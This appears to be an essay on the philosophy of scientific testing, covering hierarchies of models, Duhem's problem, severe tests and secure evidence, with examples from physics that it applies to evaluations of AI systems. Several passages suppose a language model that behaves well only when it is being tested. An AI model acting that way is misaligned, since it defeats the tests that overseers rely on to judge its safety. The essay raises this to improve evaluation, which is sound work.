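# Hierarchies of models and the background assumptions behind tests of AI systems

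## Testing one claim while assuming others

Scientists mostly test theories one piece at a time. When they measure a quantity or check a prediction, they assume much else, such as the accuracy of their instruments and the theory of how those instruments work. The result is no more reliable than those assumptions. Philosophers of science have written about this dependence since the early twentieth century. Two of them, Patrick Suppes and Deborah Mayo, describe experiments as linked levels of models, which shows where each assumption enters. Physicists have tested some of their assumptions separately. Their tests of the equivalence principle, for example, support an assumption behind many later tests of gravity. Researchers who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems also rely on background assumptions, because they infer how a system will behave, or what goals it has, from limited observations.

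### Hertz's cathode rays

In 1883 the German physicist Heinrich Hertz published experiments on cathode rays, which stream from the negative electrode (the cathode) of a glass tube when electricity passes through thin gas inside it. Some physicists thought the rays were streams of charged particles, while most German physicists thought they were a process in the aether, a medium that physicists then believed carried light. Hertz reasoned that charged particles should produce electrical effects, and he looked for these effects in two ways.

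In one experiment, Hertz looked for electric force around the rays. He wrapped a metal mantle around part of the tube and connected it to an electrometer, whose needle turns in response to charge. To learn how large an effect to expect, he put a metal rod connected to the cathode where the rays would be, and estimated that the needle swung two to three thousand scale divisions. With the rays in place of the rod, it trembled through only ten or twenty. He sometimes saw a steady deflection of 150 to 200 divisions, a sign of negative charge in the tube. But it stayed the same when he switched the rays on and off, so he attributed it to electricity unrelated to the rays.

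In the other experiment, Hertz tried to bend the rays. A thin wire in their path cast a sharp shadow on the glowing patch where they struck the glass, and any bending would move the shadow. A magnetic field half as strong as the horizontal part of the Earth's shifted it noticeably. He then placed two metal strips inside the tube, 2 cm apart on either side of the beam, and connected them to a battery of twenty cells, or roughly twenty volts. The shadow did not move. He concluded that the rays had either no electrical properties or very weak ones, and that they resembled light more than anything else known.

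Fourteen years later the British physicist J. J. Thomson tried again to bend the rays electrically, and at first he saw no deflection either. He then measured how well the gas left in the tube conducted electricity. The rays had made the gas a conductor, and a conductor that surrounds the rays screens them from electric force. In an account reprinted in *Elements and Atoms*, Thomson compared this to the metal cover of an electroscope, which shuts out external electrical effects. The conductivity fell quickly as he pumped out more gas. In a good enough vacuum the rays did bend, by an amount proportional to the voltage between the plates, and he could detect the bend with as little as two volts. At an intermediate vacuum the glowing patch moved when he first connected the battery, then slowly returned to its old position. A poorly conducting gas would produce this effect, because charge would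 slowly drift to the plates and coat them.

Hertz's attempt to bend the rays was a *local test*, a test of one narrow claim, such as the value of one parameter or the rate of one kind of behaviour. To conclude from the motionless shadow that the rays were neutral, he also needed a *background assumption*, a claim that a local test relies on but does not test. He assumed that the electric force between the strips reached the rays.

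Hertz dealt with one way this assumption could fail. He had first put charged plates outside the tube, but he suspected that charge gathering in the tube might cancel their force, so he moved to strips inside it. He missed another way, although he had some evidence of it. When he connected a stronger battery, of 240 cells, current began to flow between the strips as soon as the rays filled the space between them, because the gas there was conducting. He also assumed that any charged particles in the rays were not moving too fast for his test. A fast enough particle would bend in a magnetic field but hardly at all in an electric field of the strength he used. Hertz calculated the speed this would take and thought it improbable.

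### Duhem's problem and its converse

The difficulty has a standard name, after Pierre Duhem (1861–1916), a French physicist whose best-known work in philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Pierre Duhem*, concerns the relation between theory and experiment. A hypothesis H rarely implies anything observable by itself. It does so together with assumptions A₁ to Aₙ about the apparatus, the conditions and the rest of physics. In outline:

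- H, A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ together imply the observation O.
- O does not occur.
- Therefore at least one of H, A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ is false.

We can't tell from the argument alone which one is false. A physicist who blames H is relying on all the others, and as Duhem pointed out in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the conclusion is only as good as the confidence placed in them.

One of his examples comes from optics. Franz Neumann had assumed that the vibration in polarised light runs parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener deduced that, if so, bands of light and dark should appear when a suitably polarised beam interferes with its own reflection from a glass plate. He set up the experiment, found no such bands and declared Neumann wrong. But Wiener's deduction also assumed that the intensity of light at a point depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration there. Henri Poincaré showed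 that one could keep Neumann's proposition by assuming that intensity depends on the average potential energy instead.

Duhem thought this was the normal condition of physics. He compared a physicist with a failing theory to a doctor, who cannot dissect the patient and has to guess where the illness is from symptoms that affect the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel until he finds the broken one.

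Mayo is more hopeful. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* she argues that scientists often solve such problems because they can test auxiliary hypotheses separately from the main one. Thomson's work on the gas fits her description well. He measured its conductivity separately and learned from the result what to change in the experiment. Duhem's logical point still holds, since Thomson's measurements had assumptions too. But they were different assumptions, and he could check the explanation against a further prediction, that the deflection would appear once he had pumped out enough gas.

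Duhem's problem starts with a failed prediction, but a false assumption can also let a false hypothesis pass a test, which people notice less often. Hertz's result illustrates both. The motionless shadow was a failed prediction for the hypothesis that the rays carry charge, and a defender of that hypothesis could have replied, correctly as it turned out, that something else was at fault. The same shadow was a successful prediction for the hypothesis that the rays are neutral. The logic is the same in both cases, but a failed prediction gives people a reason to recheck their assumptions, and they usually feel no need to do so after a successful one.

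A false claim to have found something can also pass a test. In the late 1960s the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that a detector he had built showed evidence of gravitational waves. Mayo (2000) recounts in *Experimental Practice and an Error Statistical Account of Evidence* that critics suspected he had decided which patterns would count as a signal after looking at the data. The usual calculation of how likely a pattern is to arise by chance assumes that he decided beforehand. If he decided afterward, a long enough search would turn up some unusual pattern even if no wave had passed, so a low calculated probability would be little evidence of a wave. Other researchers looked for the effect in their own analyses and did not find it.

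### Severe tests

Mayo uses both cases to explain what she calls a severe test. A claim H passes a severe test with some data if two conditions hold:

1. The data fit H.
2. The test would very probably have given a worse fit with H, had H been false.

Hertz's data meet the first condition, since neutral rays would not have bent, but fail the second, because charged rays would not have bent either in that much gas. (Her short account combines the electrometer and deflection experiments; Thomson's demonstration with the gas concerned the deflection.) Hertz had done some work towards the second condition. He had used a rod to show that his electrometer could register a charge, and a magnet to show that the shadow could move. His inference still failed because neither check covered the passage of electric force through the gas.

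The gap concerned Hertz's tube, so nobody could have found it by comparing his data with his hypothesis. Peter Achinstein, the philosopher from whom Mayo took the example, argues in *Why Philosophical Theories of Evidence Are (and Ought To Be) Ignored* (2000) that it typically takes empirical investigation to establish that something is evidence for a claim. Mayo agrees, and concludes that Hertz's data were not good evidence for neutral rays even in 1883, when no one had yet found the flaw. On this view, an investigator can be entirely reasonable and still be wrong about how good the evidence is. Philosophers disagree about how far investigators must check their assumptions before they may rely on a result.

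Where probabilities are available, severity can be a number. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *We Have Ways of Making You Talk, or, Long Live Peircism-Popperism-Neyman-Pearson Thought!*, a review of Mayo's 1996 book, defines it for a passing result as

severity = P(a worse fit with H than the one observed, if H is false).

Severity is a probability about the results the test would produce, not the probability that H is true. Even a severity of 1 would not mean that the data logically imply H.

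Mayo (2010), in *Learning from Error*, insists that severity belongs to a test, a result and a claim taken together, and writes it as SEV(test, data, claim). Shalizi is therefore a little loose in calling it a property of the test. Mayo's example is a trial of a weight-loss drug in rats in which any drop in weight, however small, counts as a sign that the drug works. If weight drops, the claim that the drug works passes with low severity, because such a sensitive test would pick up a drop from almost any cause. If weight doesn't drop, the claim that the drug has no effect passes with high severity. So it only makes sense to ask whether the trial is severe for a specific result and claim.

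The same goes for Hertz. The motionless shadow in his experiment was good evidence that a battery of twenty cells does not visibly bend cathode rays in a tube containing that much gas. He needed the background assumption only to go from that claim to a conclusion about the nature of the rays.

Judging a test's severity does not always require a calculation. Mayo imagines checking whether she has gained weight since she left for London. She steps on several well-calibrated scales, none shows a change, and all of them register the extra weight when she picks up a one-pound potato. She may then infer that any gain is smaller than the scales can easily detect. A sceptic could object that the scales work on objects of known weight and fail only when the weight is unknown, but Mayo replies that this would require the scales to read her mind.

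### Tests of AI systems

Most of the AI systems discussed here are language models. A language model is a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Developers train it on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. As the network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, which researchers call its *activations*.

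Researchers test both the behaviour and the internal workings of such systems. In a *behavioural evaluation*, they give the model a set of inputs and score its outputs, for instance by counting how often it complies with dangerous requests. To study the internal workings, they often train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the model's activations, such as whether the statement the model is processing is true.

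An invented example shows how a background assumption affects severity. A developer gives a model 1,000 requests, drawn at random from the kind it will receive in use, and finds no harmful answers. The claim being tested is that the model answers fewer than 0.5 per cent of such requests harmfully. If the true rate were 0.5 per cent, the chance of finding no harmful answers would be 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.7 per cent, and even lower if the rate were higher. The claim therefore passes with a severity above 99 per cent.

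That figure assumes that the model responds to a request in the test as it would to the same request from a customer. Suppose instead that it never gives a harmful answer under test, however it behaves in use. A clean result is then certain for any rate of harm in use, so the severity of the test of the claim about use is zero. The 1,000 answers are the same in both cases and remain good evidence about the model's behaviour in tests, but another 10,000 would not improve the test of the claim about use. Mayo could dismiss the idea of scales that give wrong readings only when the weight is unknown, because a scale cannot respond to what anyone knows. A language model does respond to the text it receives, which may differ between tests and ordinary use, so her reply does not apply here.

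Tests of AI systems rest on many background assumptions, and four of them carry a great deal of weight:

- The data are sound, which means that the recorded outputs and scores measure what the researchers intended them to measure.
- Behaviour under test matches behaviour in use.
- Concepts are directions in a network's activations, so that a suitable weighted sum of those numbers shows how strongly a concept such as truth or deception is present.
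- Behaviour reveals goals, so that researchers can work out from what a system does which outcomes it is pursuing.

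## Primary, experimental and data models

Several assumptions stood between the shadow in Hertz's tube and his conclusion about cathode rays. Suppes (1962), in *Models of Data*, complained that philosophers usually skipped this middle ground. They wrote as if a theory gets its connection to the world once someone says which of its terms stand for which observable things. Suppes thought that a whole hierarchy of models stands between a theory and an experiment. (A model in this sense is a description that meets a theory's requirements, not an AI system.)

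### Suppes's learning experiment

His example comes from psychology. A subject sits in front of a panel with two keys and a light above each. On every trial a signal tells the subject to press a key, and afterwards one of the two lights comes on to reinforce the choice of the key beneath it. The theory under test, linear response theory, concerns how these lights change the subject's habits. If p is the probability that the subject presses the left key, then on the next trial it becomes

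- (1 − θ)p + θ, if the left light came on;
- (1 − θ)p, if the right light came on.

Here θ is a learning parameter greater than 0 and no greater than 1. Someone with a θ of 0.1 who presses left half the time will press left 55 per cent of the time after one left light and 45 per cent after one right light.

Nobody can compare this theory directly with an experimenter's records. It describes infinite sequences of trials, while a real experiment stops, in Suppes's example after 600. Its central quantity, θ, appears nowhere in the records, which only list keys and lights. And it has no terms for most of what goes on in the room, such as the distance between the keys (20 cm) or how long the signal stays on (3.5 seconds). Suppes therefore puts three further levels between the theory and the general conditions in the room:

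- At the top are the linear response models, where the problem is to estimate θ and judge how well the theory fits.
- Models of the experiment fix the number of trials and the probability that each light follows each key. With four possible outcomes per trial, they allow 4⁶⁰⁰ different sequences for each subject.
- Models of the data contain only the sequences that the experimenter recorded, perhaps 40 of them for 40 subjects, and only if these pass certain checks.
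- Experimental design covers matters such as which key is on the left for which subject, and how the experimenter assigns subjects to groups.
- At the bottom are the *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") conditions: noise, lighting, bad smells, even the phases of the moon. Experimenters control some of these and assume that the rest do no harm.

The checks on the data test whether the lights behaved as the experimenter intended. If the left light was meant to follow a left press 60 per cent of the time, that rate should hold for every subject, regardless of what happened on earlier trials, and should stay the same from the beginning of the experiment to the end. Suppes calls this last property stationarity. One subject's record has too little data to test it, with only a single outcome for each trial, so the experimenter adds up the records of all the subjects and checks whether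 the rate varies over the trials by more than chance would explain. By the usual convention, the records pass if the probability of getting at least that much variation by chance alone is 5 per cent or more.

None of these checks depends on whether linear response theory is true. The lights may have drifted whether or not people learn as the theory describes. Suppes insists on this separation, since the criteria for a data model are meant to determine whether the experiment was well run. A problem at any level below the top is a weakness of the experiment, and he regretted having no room to cite bad experiments that people had wrongly taken to refute a theory.

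He gave one example of how the checks can fail. To get a rate of 60 per cent, some experimenters arranged the lights so that in every block of ten left presses exactly six brought on the left light. If the lights came on at random, the chance of exactly six in ten would be about one in four, and the chance of getting it in every block of a long experiment would be close to zero. The arrangement also makes the lights depend on what came before, because after six in a block no more can follow until the next block starts.

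Suppes also saw a limit to such checks. For any finite list of tests, a sceptic could build a plainly unsuitable sequence that passes them all. If the tests detect patterns up to four trials long, the sceptic can use one five trials long. Suppes's practical answer was that good experimenters take their sequences from published tables of random numbers, which others have already examined with a wide range of tests, so the experimenters need not repeat them all.

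### Mayo's version

Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, uses this scheme to sort out what can go wrong in an inquiry, and where, whereas Suppes wanted to state the formal relations between the levels in the language of set theory. The *primary model* states the scientific question or hypothesis. The *experimental model* restates that question for one kind of experiment and specifies how to answer it from the data. The *data model* is the raw records put into the form the analysis needs, together with checks that its assumptions hold.

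| Level | What it asks | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Primary model | Which narrow questions would help to answer the scientific one? | The hypothesis is false, or a quantity differs from its supposed value |
| Experimental model | What should this kind of experiment show if the hypothesis is true, and how will the data decide? | The test is not severe enough, or nobody can work out how often it would mislead |
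| Data model | What form must the records take, and do they meet the assumptions of the experimental model? | The records violate those assumptions |
| Design, data generation and *ceteris paribus* conditions | How should investigators produce the data, and control or allow for outside influences? | An outside factor gets confused with the one under study |

The experimental model describes what to expect in an experiment of the chosen kind if the hypothesis is true, though still in idealised terms, as if planes were frictionless and instruments free of error. It also includes the statistical method for comparing this expectation with the data, which covers how to estimate the quantity in question, how to measure the distance between prediction and result, and how large a distance still counts as agreement. Mayo admits that she goes beyond Suppes in including the statistical method here.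 She needs it because her notion of severity depends on how often a test would give a certain result, which depends on the method as well as the hypothesis.

Mayo also merges Suppes's two lowest levels. He kept *ceteris paribus* conditions separate because experimenters assume them without checking, but she points out that which conditions need checking can change. A psychologist may ignore the sex of the experimenter for years, then need to test it separately once someone suspects that it affects how subjects respond.

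Mayo treats checking an assumption as a secondary question, with its own data model. The summary that answers the primary question usually can't be used for this, because the investigators averaged away the details that would reveal a fault when they made it. They have to go back to the records and arrange them differently, or "remodel" them. Suppes's check on stationarity, for example, ignores what the subjects learned and tracks the lights across the trials, whereas an estimate of θ depends on how the subjects' presses respond to the lights.

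These secondary tests can usually be cruder than the primary one, since many statistical methods still work when their assumptions are slightly violated. Some need no statistics. Investigators can often spot a broken instrument from an absurd reading, and they may know a procedure for generating data well enough to rely on it without fresh checks. When they do find a violation, they can sometimes correct for it by working out what the data would have been without it.

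### The 1919 eclipse

Mayo's running example is a test of general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. The theory predicts that light bends as it passes the sun, so that stars near the sun in the sky appear slightly further from it than they otherwise would. The sun's glare normally hides these stars, but during the total eclipse of 29 May 1919, two British expeditions photographed them, one at Sobral in northern Brazil and the other on Principe, an island off West Africa. The physicist Arthur Eddington went to Principe. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, stayed in England and directed the analysis of the Sobral photographs.

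At the level of the primary model, Dyson, Eddington and Davidson (1920), in *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field*, reduced a question about the nature of gravity to the size of one number, the shift of a star right at the sun's edge. They wanted to distinguish three possibilities. The star might not shift at all, it might shift by 0.87 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) if light falls under Newton's law of gravity as ordinary matter does, or it might shift by 1.75 arcseconds, as Einstein's theory requires.

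That left open what caused the shift. In *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* (1996), a later chapter of her book, Mayo describes how physicists debated the cause until about 1921. H. F. Newall suggested that the sun's corona, its thin outer atmosphere, had acted as a lens. F. A. Lindemann replied that a lens of the required strength would contain far more matter than the corona's brightness allowed, and that comets passing through it should have burned up. Even after these alternatives failed, Eddington claimed support only for Einstein's law of gravitation, not for the rest of his theory.

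The experimental model had to connect the predicted number with stars that the astronomers could measure. None sat at the sun's edge. The nearest usable ones were at least two solar radii from the sun's centre, where the predicted shift is only about 1 arcsecond. Nor could anyone see a shift directly. The astronomers had to compare a star's position in the eclipse photograph with its position in one taken at night, when the sun was elsewhere, and two photographs never match exactly. One may be slightly rotated, displaced or magnified relative to the other. Dyson and colleagues wrote the difference in a star's position, across and up the plate, as

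Dₓ = a·x + b·y + c + α·Eₓ

Dᵧ = d·x + e·y + f + α·Eᵧ

Here x and y are the star's coordinates on the plate. The constants a and e allow for a difference in scale, b and d mainly for rotation, and c and f for displacement. Eₓ and Eᵧ come from the theory and describe a shift directly away from the sun that gets smaller with distance. The unknown α is the size of that shift at a standard distance of 50 arcminutes (five-sixths of a degree) from the sun's centre.

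Astronomers can separate α from a change of scale because the two have different patterns. Kennefick (2009), in *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*, explains that both move stars outward, but magnification moves the stars far from the centre of the plate most, while gravity moves those near the sun most. With enough stars at different distances, the astronomers could use least squares, a standard method that picks the values of the unknowns that minimise the sum of the squared mismatches. Astronomers already used it to measure even smaller shifts in the positions of stars.

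The data model began with eight plates that Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson exposed at Sobral through a telescope with a 4-inch lens. Cloud spoiled one, and the other seven each showed the same seven stars. In July, when the sun had moved away, they photographed the same stars at night and brought home seven comparison plates. They also took one photograph through the back of the glass, which reversed the image. In Greenwich, the measurers could then lay this "scale plate" film to film against every other plate and record the small distances between the two images of each star. Two people measured each plate, in two positions.

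The team could not read the deflection directly from these measurements, so they used least squares to calculate a value of α for each plate. They then subtracted the average for the comparison plates from the average for the eclipse plates, which removed the errors of the scale plate and left a deflection of 0.625 arcseconds at the standard distance. The sun's radius that day was 15.8 arcminutes, so this corresponds to 0.625 × 50/15.8, or 1.98 arcseconds, at the sun's edge.

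The team put the probable error at about 6 per cent, or 0.12 arcseconds, so half of such results should fall within that distance of the true value. Eddington allowed twice the probable error on either side, giving a range of 1.74 to 2.22 arcseconds, which just includes Einstein's value but is far from Newton's. The Principe plates gave 1.61 arcseconds with a probable error of 0.30. Eddington thought they were just about sufficient to rule out the Newtonian value, and that the Sobral plates were practically conclusive. Mayo's calculation agrees, since the claim that the deflection exceeds the Newtonian value of 0.87 passes with a severity of about 0.95 on the Principe result and very nearly 1 on the Sobral result.

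The lowest level consists of things the two men did in Brazil. They put up screens against the wind and shaded the telescope tubes from the sun. A helper called out the beats of a metronome so they could time the exposures. They hardened the photographic films with formalin, because warm developing fluid could soften and distort them. Before leaving for the coast in June, they marked how the mirrors sat in their mounts so they could put them back the same way for the July photographs.

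All this was meant to satisfy the assumption that nothing important differed between the eclipse plates and the comparison plates except the sun's gravity. Dyson and colleagues checked this assumption with a remodelled version of the data. They used the constants for the individual plates, since the single average of 1.98 could not be used to test it, and allowed for the known effects of the Earth's atmosphere and motion. If the telescope had worked properly, the scale measured across the plate should match the scale measured up it. The two agreed well enough. The team found a slight change of scale in the later July plates and a small discrepancy in rotation, which they judged too small to matter. The star images also looked alike in both sets.

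### The second set of plates from Sobral

The 4-inch telescope was the backup. The main instrument at Sobral was an astrographic telescope, a type with a wide field of view, built for mapping the sky. It lay fixed on the ground while clockwork turned a large mirror to keep the stars in view. In the early hours after the eclipse, Crommelin and Davidson developed four of its plates and found the stars blurred. At 3 a.m. they wrote that they doubted "whether much can be got from these plates." The focus had been good two nights earlier, and it was good again in July, although nobody had adjusted anything. They blamed the sun's heat, which had probably made the mirror expand unevenly.

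The team in Greenwich measured them anyway. The results ranged from 0 to 1.91 arcseconds depending on the plate and averaged 0.86, almost exactly the Newtonian value. A calculation from the brightest stars gave 0.93. But the report gave these plates "much less weight" than those from the 4-inch telescope, and its conclusion did not rely on them.

In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour accused Dyson and Eddington of throwing out a good part of the data. They saw no decisive reason to reject the astrographic plates from Sobral while keeping those from Principe, where Eddington had used the same type of telescope and photographed a few stars through cloud. Others have suggested a motive. Eddington was a pacifist and an enthusiast for Einstein's theory, and he is said to have hoped that a British confirmation of a German's theory would help reconcile the two countries after the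 war.

The suggested motive does not fit the archives very well. Kennefick found Dyson's handwriting at many key points in the Sobral calculations, but found none of Eddington's. A letter from October 1919 shows that Eddington learned of the 4-inch result from Dyson, who must therefore have made the decision. Dyson was sceptical of relativity and later wrote that the result was contrary to what he expected. *The 1919 eclipse results which verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (2020) also attributes the exclusion to Dyson's team at Greenwich.

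This clears Eddington, but someone without a bias can still make a bad decision. The better defence concerns the plates themselves. For the brightest stars, Dyson and colleagues reduced the equations to

α + 0.24e = 0.0435,

in the units of their measuring machine, where e is again the difference in scale. Their blurred plates gave a value for e of 0.082, which makes α 0.024, or 0.93 arcseconds at the sun's edge. If the heat had blurred the images without changing their scale, e would be only 0.020, from the known effects of the atmosphere and the Earth's motion. Then α is 0.039, which comes to 1.52 arcseconds. So the same measurements gave a value near Newton's or a value near Einstein's depending on one number, which described the telescope and which blurred images were badly suited to fix.

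Kennefick suspects that this persuaded Dyson's team. To get the Newtonian value, one had to assume that the telescope's magnification had changed during the eclipse, which meant that it had not worked as intended. *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019) makes the same point from Dyson's surviving calculations. Mayo's objection is that the plates allowed no usable estimate of error. One could measure the scatter among them, but that would not reveal a change of scale that affected them all. She adds that Newton's many defenders at the time would hardly have accepted the exclusion if they had seen a way to fault it.

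In 1979 astronomers at the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the plates with a modern machine and computer analysis. Kennefick reports that the 4-inch plates gave 1.90 ± 0.11 arcseconds, close to the original figure, and the astrographic plates gave 1.55 ± 0.34. Einstein's value is well within the astrographic range, while Newton's is two standard errors below 1.55. This is good evidence that the original 0.93 was wrong, though Dyson could not have known it in 1919. The philosopher Samuel Schindler, however, wrote that Kennefick's arguments are ineffective against Earman and Glymour's critique.

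The exclusion seems justified, with one reservation. Suppes required that the criteria for a data model not depend on how well the data fit the theory, and the focus of a star image meets that requirement. Crommelin and Davidson wrote down their doubts before anyone had measured the plates, and the report printed the unfavorable figures for each plate so readers could judge for themselves. But Dyson's team knew the result of the astrographic plates when they decided how little weight to give them, and nobody can say whether they would have been as strict with blurred plates that gave 1.75. A rule fixed in advance, such as a limit on changes in focus, would have removed this doubt.

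The Principe plates are harder to defend. They showed too few stars for Eddington to work out the scale from the eclipse photographs, so he took it from night-time plates he had taken of a different part of the sky. He argued that the temperature on the island had hardly changed, which is plausible, but he had no direct check. The conclusion therefore rests mostly on the seven plates from the 4-inch telescope.

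### Karaca's objection

The astronomers of 1919 kept all their plates, including the bad ones, but many modern experiments produce far more data than anyone can keep. Karaca argues in *Lessons from the Large Hadron Collider for model-based experimentation* that the hierarchy of models has no place for the step in which experimenters decide which data to record.

The example is ATLAS, one of the two experiments that discovered the Higgs boson in 2012 at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. In the collider's early years, bunches of protons crossed inside the detector about 40 million times a second, and nearly all of these events involved processes physicists already understood. An automatic system called a trigger selected the interesting events in three stages. Fast electronics accepted or rejected each event within 2.5 microseconds and let through 75,000 to 100,000 a second. Software cut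 these to about 2,000 a second and then to about 200, so only about one event in 200,000 went into permanent storage.

The physicists took the criteria for this selection from the theories they wanted to test. For example, the standard theory of particle physics predicts that a Higgs boson will sometimes decay into two photons, so one criterion accepted events with at least two photons above a certain energy. Karaca calls this arrangement a model of data acquisition and says that Suppes and Mayo treat this part of an experiment as a black box. Adding another level at the bottom of their hierarchy would not help, because their scheme connects a theory to the data through the experimental model, whereas at ATLAS the theory directly shapes what the detector records.

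Karaca accepts the rest of the scheme. The physicists processed the stored events before testing for the Higgs boson. They calculated the combined mass of each pair of photons, plotted how often each mass occurred, and compared the plot with what known processes would produce. The plot had an excess near 126.5 GeV, a unit particle physicists use for mass and energy. This plot is a data model in exactly the sense that Suppes and Mayo intended.

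In *Models of Experiments*, the philosopher Ronald Giere similarly objects that Suppes's "model of the experiment" is too abstract, because it amounts to a set of possible sequences of results. To understand the data from a gamma-ray telescope on a satellite, one needs to know about the detectors, the computers that process their signals and the people who run them. Little of this knowledge concerns the theory under test, which in Giere's example is about how stars produce heavy elements. The software also turns individual detections into a picture automatically, so what scientists see is already a data model.

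Mayo's account partly meets Karaca's objection, because its lowest level covers how investigators plan and generate data, including the procedures for their instruments. A trigger clearly belongs there. A direct link from theory to this level is also less of a problem than Karaca suggests. The eclipse expeditions had such a link. Astronomers photographed stars close to the sun because of the theory, and Dyson chose the eclipse of 1919 because an unusual number of bright stars would be near the sun. Mayo remarks that it makes no difference whether one draws the levels as a hierarchy or as a flow chart. The objection has more force against Suppes, who held that a theory at one level gets its empirical meaning through connections to the level below.

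But Mayo mostly lists tasks for the lowest level and says little about how to check that investigators have carried them out. Her main method for checking assumptions is to go back to the records and remodel them, but there are no records of the events that a trigger discards. Karaca argues that the selection does not make the test circular, because the criteria apply only to collisions that have already happened and so cannot affect them. That is right, but the selection could still leave a misleading sample, for instance if the trigger accepted ordinary events more often than the physicists assumed when they calculated what to expect without a Higgs boson.

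Testing an assumption about the trigger therefore requires more than the events the trigger selected. One option is to keep a sample of what it would normally reject. ATLAS already stores a small fraction of the low-energy events that would otherwise swamp the system, mainly to look for unexpected physics, and such a sample can also show what the main criteria leave out. Developers who delete failed runs of an AI test before anyone looks at them are likewise left with only the runs they kept. The dispute over the Sobral plates could move forward after sixty years because the observatory had kept the plates.

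## What it means to secure an assumption

The team in Greenwich could check the scale of the 4-inch plates from Sobral, but Eddington had no direct check on the scale of his plates from Principe. The philosopher Kent Staley has tried to explain what investigators gain from such a check. His account concerns *evidence claims*, which are claims that some data are evidence for a hypothesis. In *Securing Scientific Evidence*, Staley (2008) calls such a claim *secure*, relative to what the investigators know, if it stays true in every scenario they cannot rule out.

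For example, the developer whose language model gave no harmful answers in 1,000 test requests might claim that this result is evidence about how the model treats customers. That claim is not secure if the developer can't rule out that the model behaves well only when it is being tested.

Security is separate from the *strength* of the evidence, which is how strongly the data support the hypothesis. Investigators take their assumptions for granted when they assess strength, so a larger test can make the evidence look stronger without making the claim more secure.

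A claim's security is also separate from the truth of its assumptions. If the model does behave the same way in tests and in use, the evidence claim is true, but it stays insecure until the developer learns enough to rule out the possibility that the model behaves differently. A claim can also be secure when one of its assumptions is false, if the data would still be evidence for the conclusion. Few claims are secure in every respect, so Staley (2011) speaks of partial security in *Using Inferential Robustness to Establish the Security of an Evidence Claim*.

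In an earlier paper, *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims* (2004), Staley proposes two questions about any assumption:

1. How strong is the evidence for it?
2. How much does the evidence claim depend on it?

A poorly supported assumption does little harm if little depends on it. How much depends on an assumption matters even when it is well supported, since investigators can misjudge the support.

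### Three strategies

The most obvious strategy is to support the assumption with evidence of its own, as Thomson did when he measured the conductivity of the gas in his tube.

Staley distinguishes two roles that data can play. *First-order evidence* gives a reason to believe the hypothesis, as the bending of the rays gave a reason to believe that they carry charge. *Second-order evidence* gives a reason to believe that some other data are first-order evidence. The same data can play either role, depending on the argument. But data that support one assumption are not necessarily second-order evidence, because another assumption may still fail. Hertz's check with the magnet, for example, left his assumption about the gas untested.

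Investigators can instead weaken the conclusion until it no longer needs the assumption. Hertz could have reported what his battery did to the rays without claiming anything about their nature. Physicists do something similar when they widen their error bars.

Ritson and Staley (2020), in *How uncertainty can save measurement from circularity and holism*, discuss a measurement from ATLAS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists measured how often colliding protons produce W bosons, which are heavy, short-lived particles. To analyse the data they needed simulations, which required an assumption about how the quarks and gluons inside a proton share its momentum. Theory alone does not settle this, and physicists have several competing descriptions. They also use measurements like this one to choose among those descriptions, which looks circular.

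The physicists deal with this by repeating the analysis under the plausible alternatives. In an invented example, two theories predict 10 and 12 for some quantity, and the first analysis gives 10.2 with a statistical uncertainty of 0.3. Under the alternative assumptions, the answer ranges from 9.9 to 10.6. The physicists add a systematic uncertainty of 0.4 to cover this spread, and report 10.2 ± 0.3 ± 0.4. The result still counts against 12 whichever alternative is right, even if the first analysis assumed the theory that predicts 10.

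This method makes the measurement less sensitive. If the answers had ranged from 9.9 to 12.1, the error bars would have covered both predictions, and the measurement could not have distinguished between them. This happened with an ATLAS measurement of W production relative to production of another particle, the Z boson, which was compatible with competing descriptions of the proton. The method also protects only against alternatives that someone thought to try.

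The last strategy is to add tests that rest on different assumptions. Staley compares investigators who have such tests to an engineer with more material than a bridge's pilings require, who can either reinforce the pilings or build extra ones. Investigators can likewise use a second test to support the assumptions behind the first, which addresses the first of Staley's questions. Or they can keep it as back-up evidence, which would still support the conclusion if the first test proved unsound. This addresses the second question, because the conclusion then depends less on any one assumption.

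### When agreement misleads

Agreement between two tests does not always show that either is reliable. Staley imagines two particle detectors that work on different physical principles, placed one behind the other so that a particle passing through one will almost certainly pass through the other. Both give a signal at nearly the same moment, which seems to show that the first detector is reliable.

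Suppose, though, that the second detector has a 50 per cent chance of giving a signal when no particle is there. Its agreement with the first detector is then a very poor test of the first, because they would agree half the time even if the first signal were false. Staley calls this agreement *spurious convergence* and says that it has no evidential value, which is slightly too strong. If the second detector nearly always responds to a real particle, agreement is about twice as likely when the first signal is genuine as when it is false.

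The detectors may also share an assumption. Although they have separate mechanisms, both may depend on the same shield to keep out everything except the particle the physicists are looking for. If some other radiation gets through the shield, it can set off both detectors at once.

*Discriminant validation* can catch both faults. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued in 1959 that researchers must check that different measures of a trait agree, and also that each measure does not agree with things it should be unrelated to. For the detectors, this means keeping the particles away and counting how often both still give a signal. The noisy detector will still go off for about half of the first one's false signals, and the leak will still set off both detectors together more often than chance would.

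### The top quark

Staley's main example of physicists using these methods is the evidence for the top quark that the CDF collaboration at Fermilab, near Chicago, announced in April 1994. The top quark was the last of the six kinds of quark to be found. CDF's detector recorded collisions between protons and antiprotons. If a collision produced a top quark and its antiparticle, these would nearly always decay into two W bosons and two bottom quarks. Other processes can leave similar traces, so CDF counted candidate events and compared the total with the background, the number it expected from those other processes alone.

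It did this in three ways. One search looked for collisions in which the two W bosons each decayed into a lepton (here an electron or a muon) and a neutrino. The other two looked for one such decay along with a sign of a bottom quark. In one of them the sign was a low-energy lepton. In the other it was particle tracks that began a short distance from the collision, because a bottom quark travels a little before it decays.

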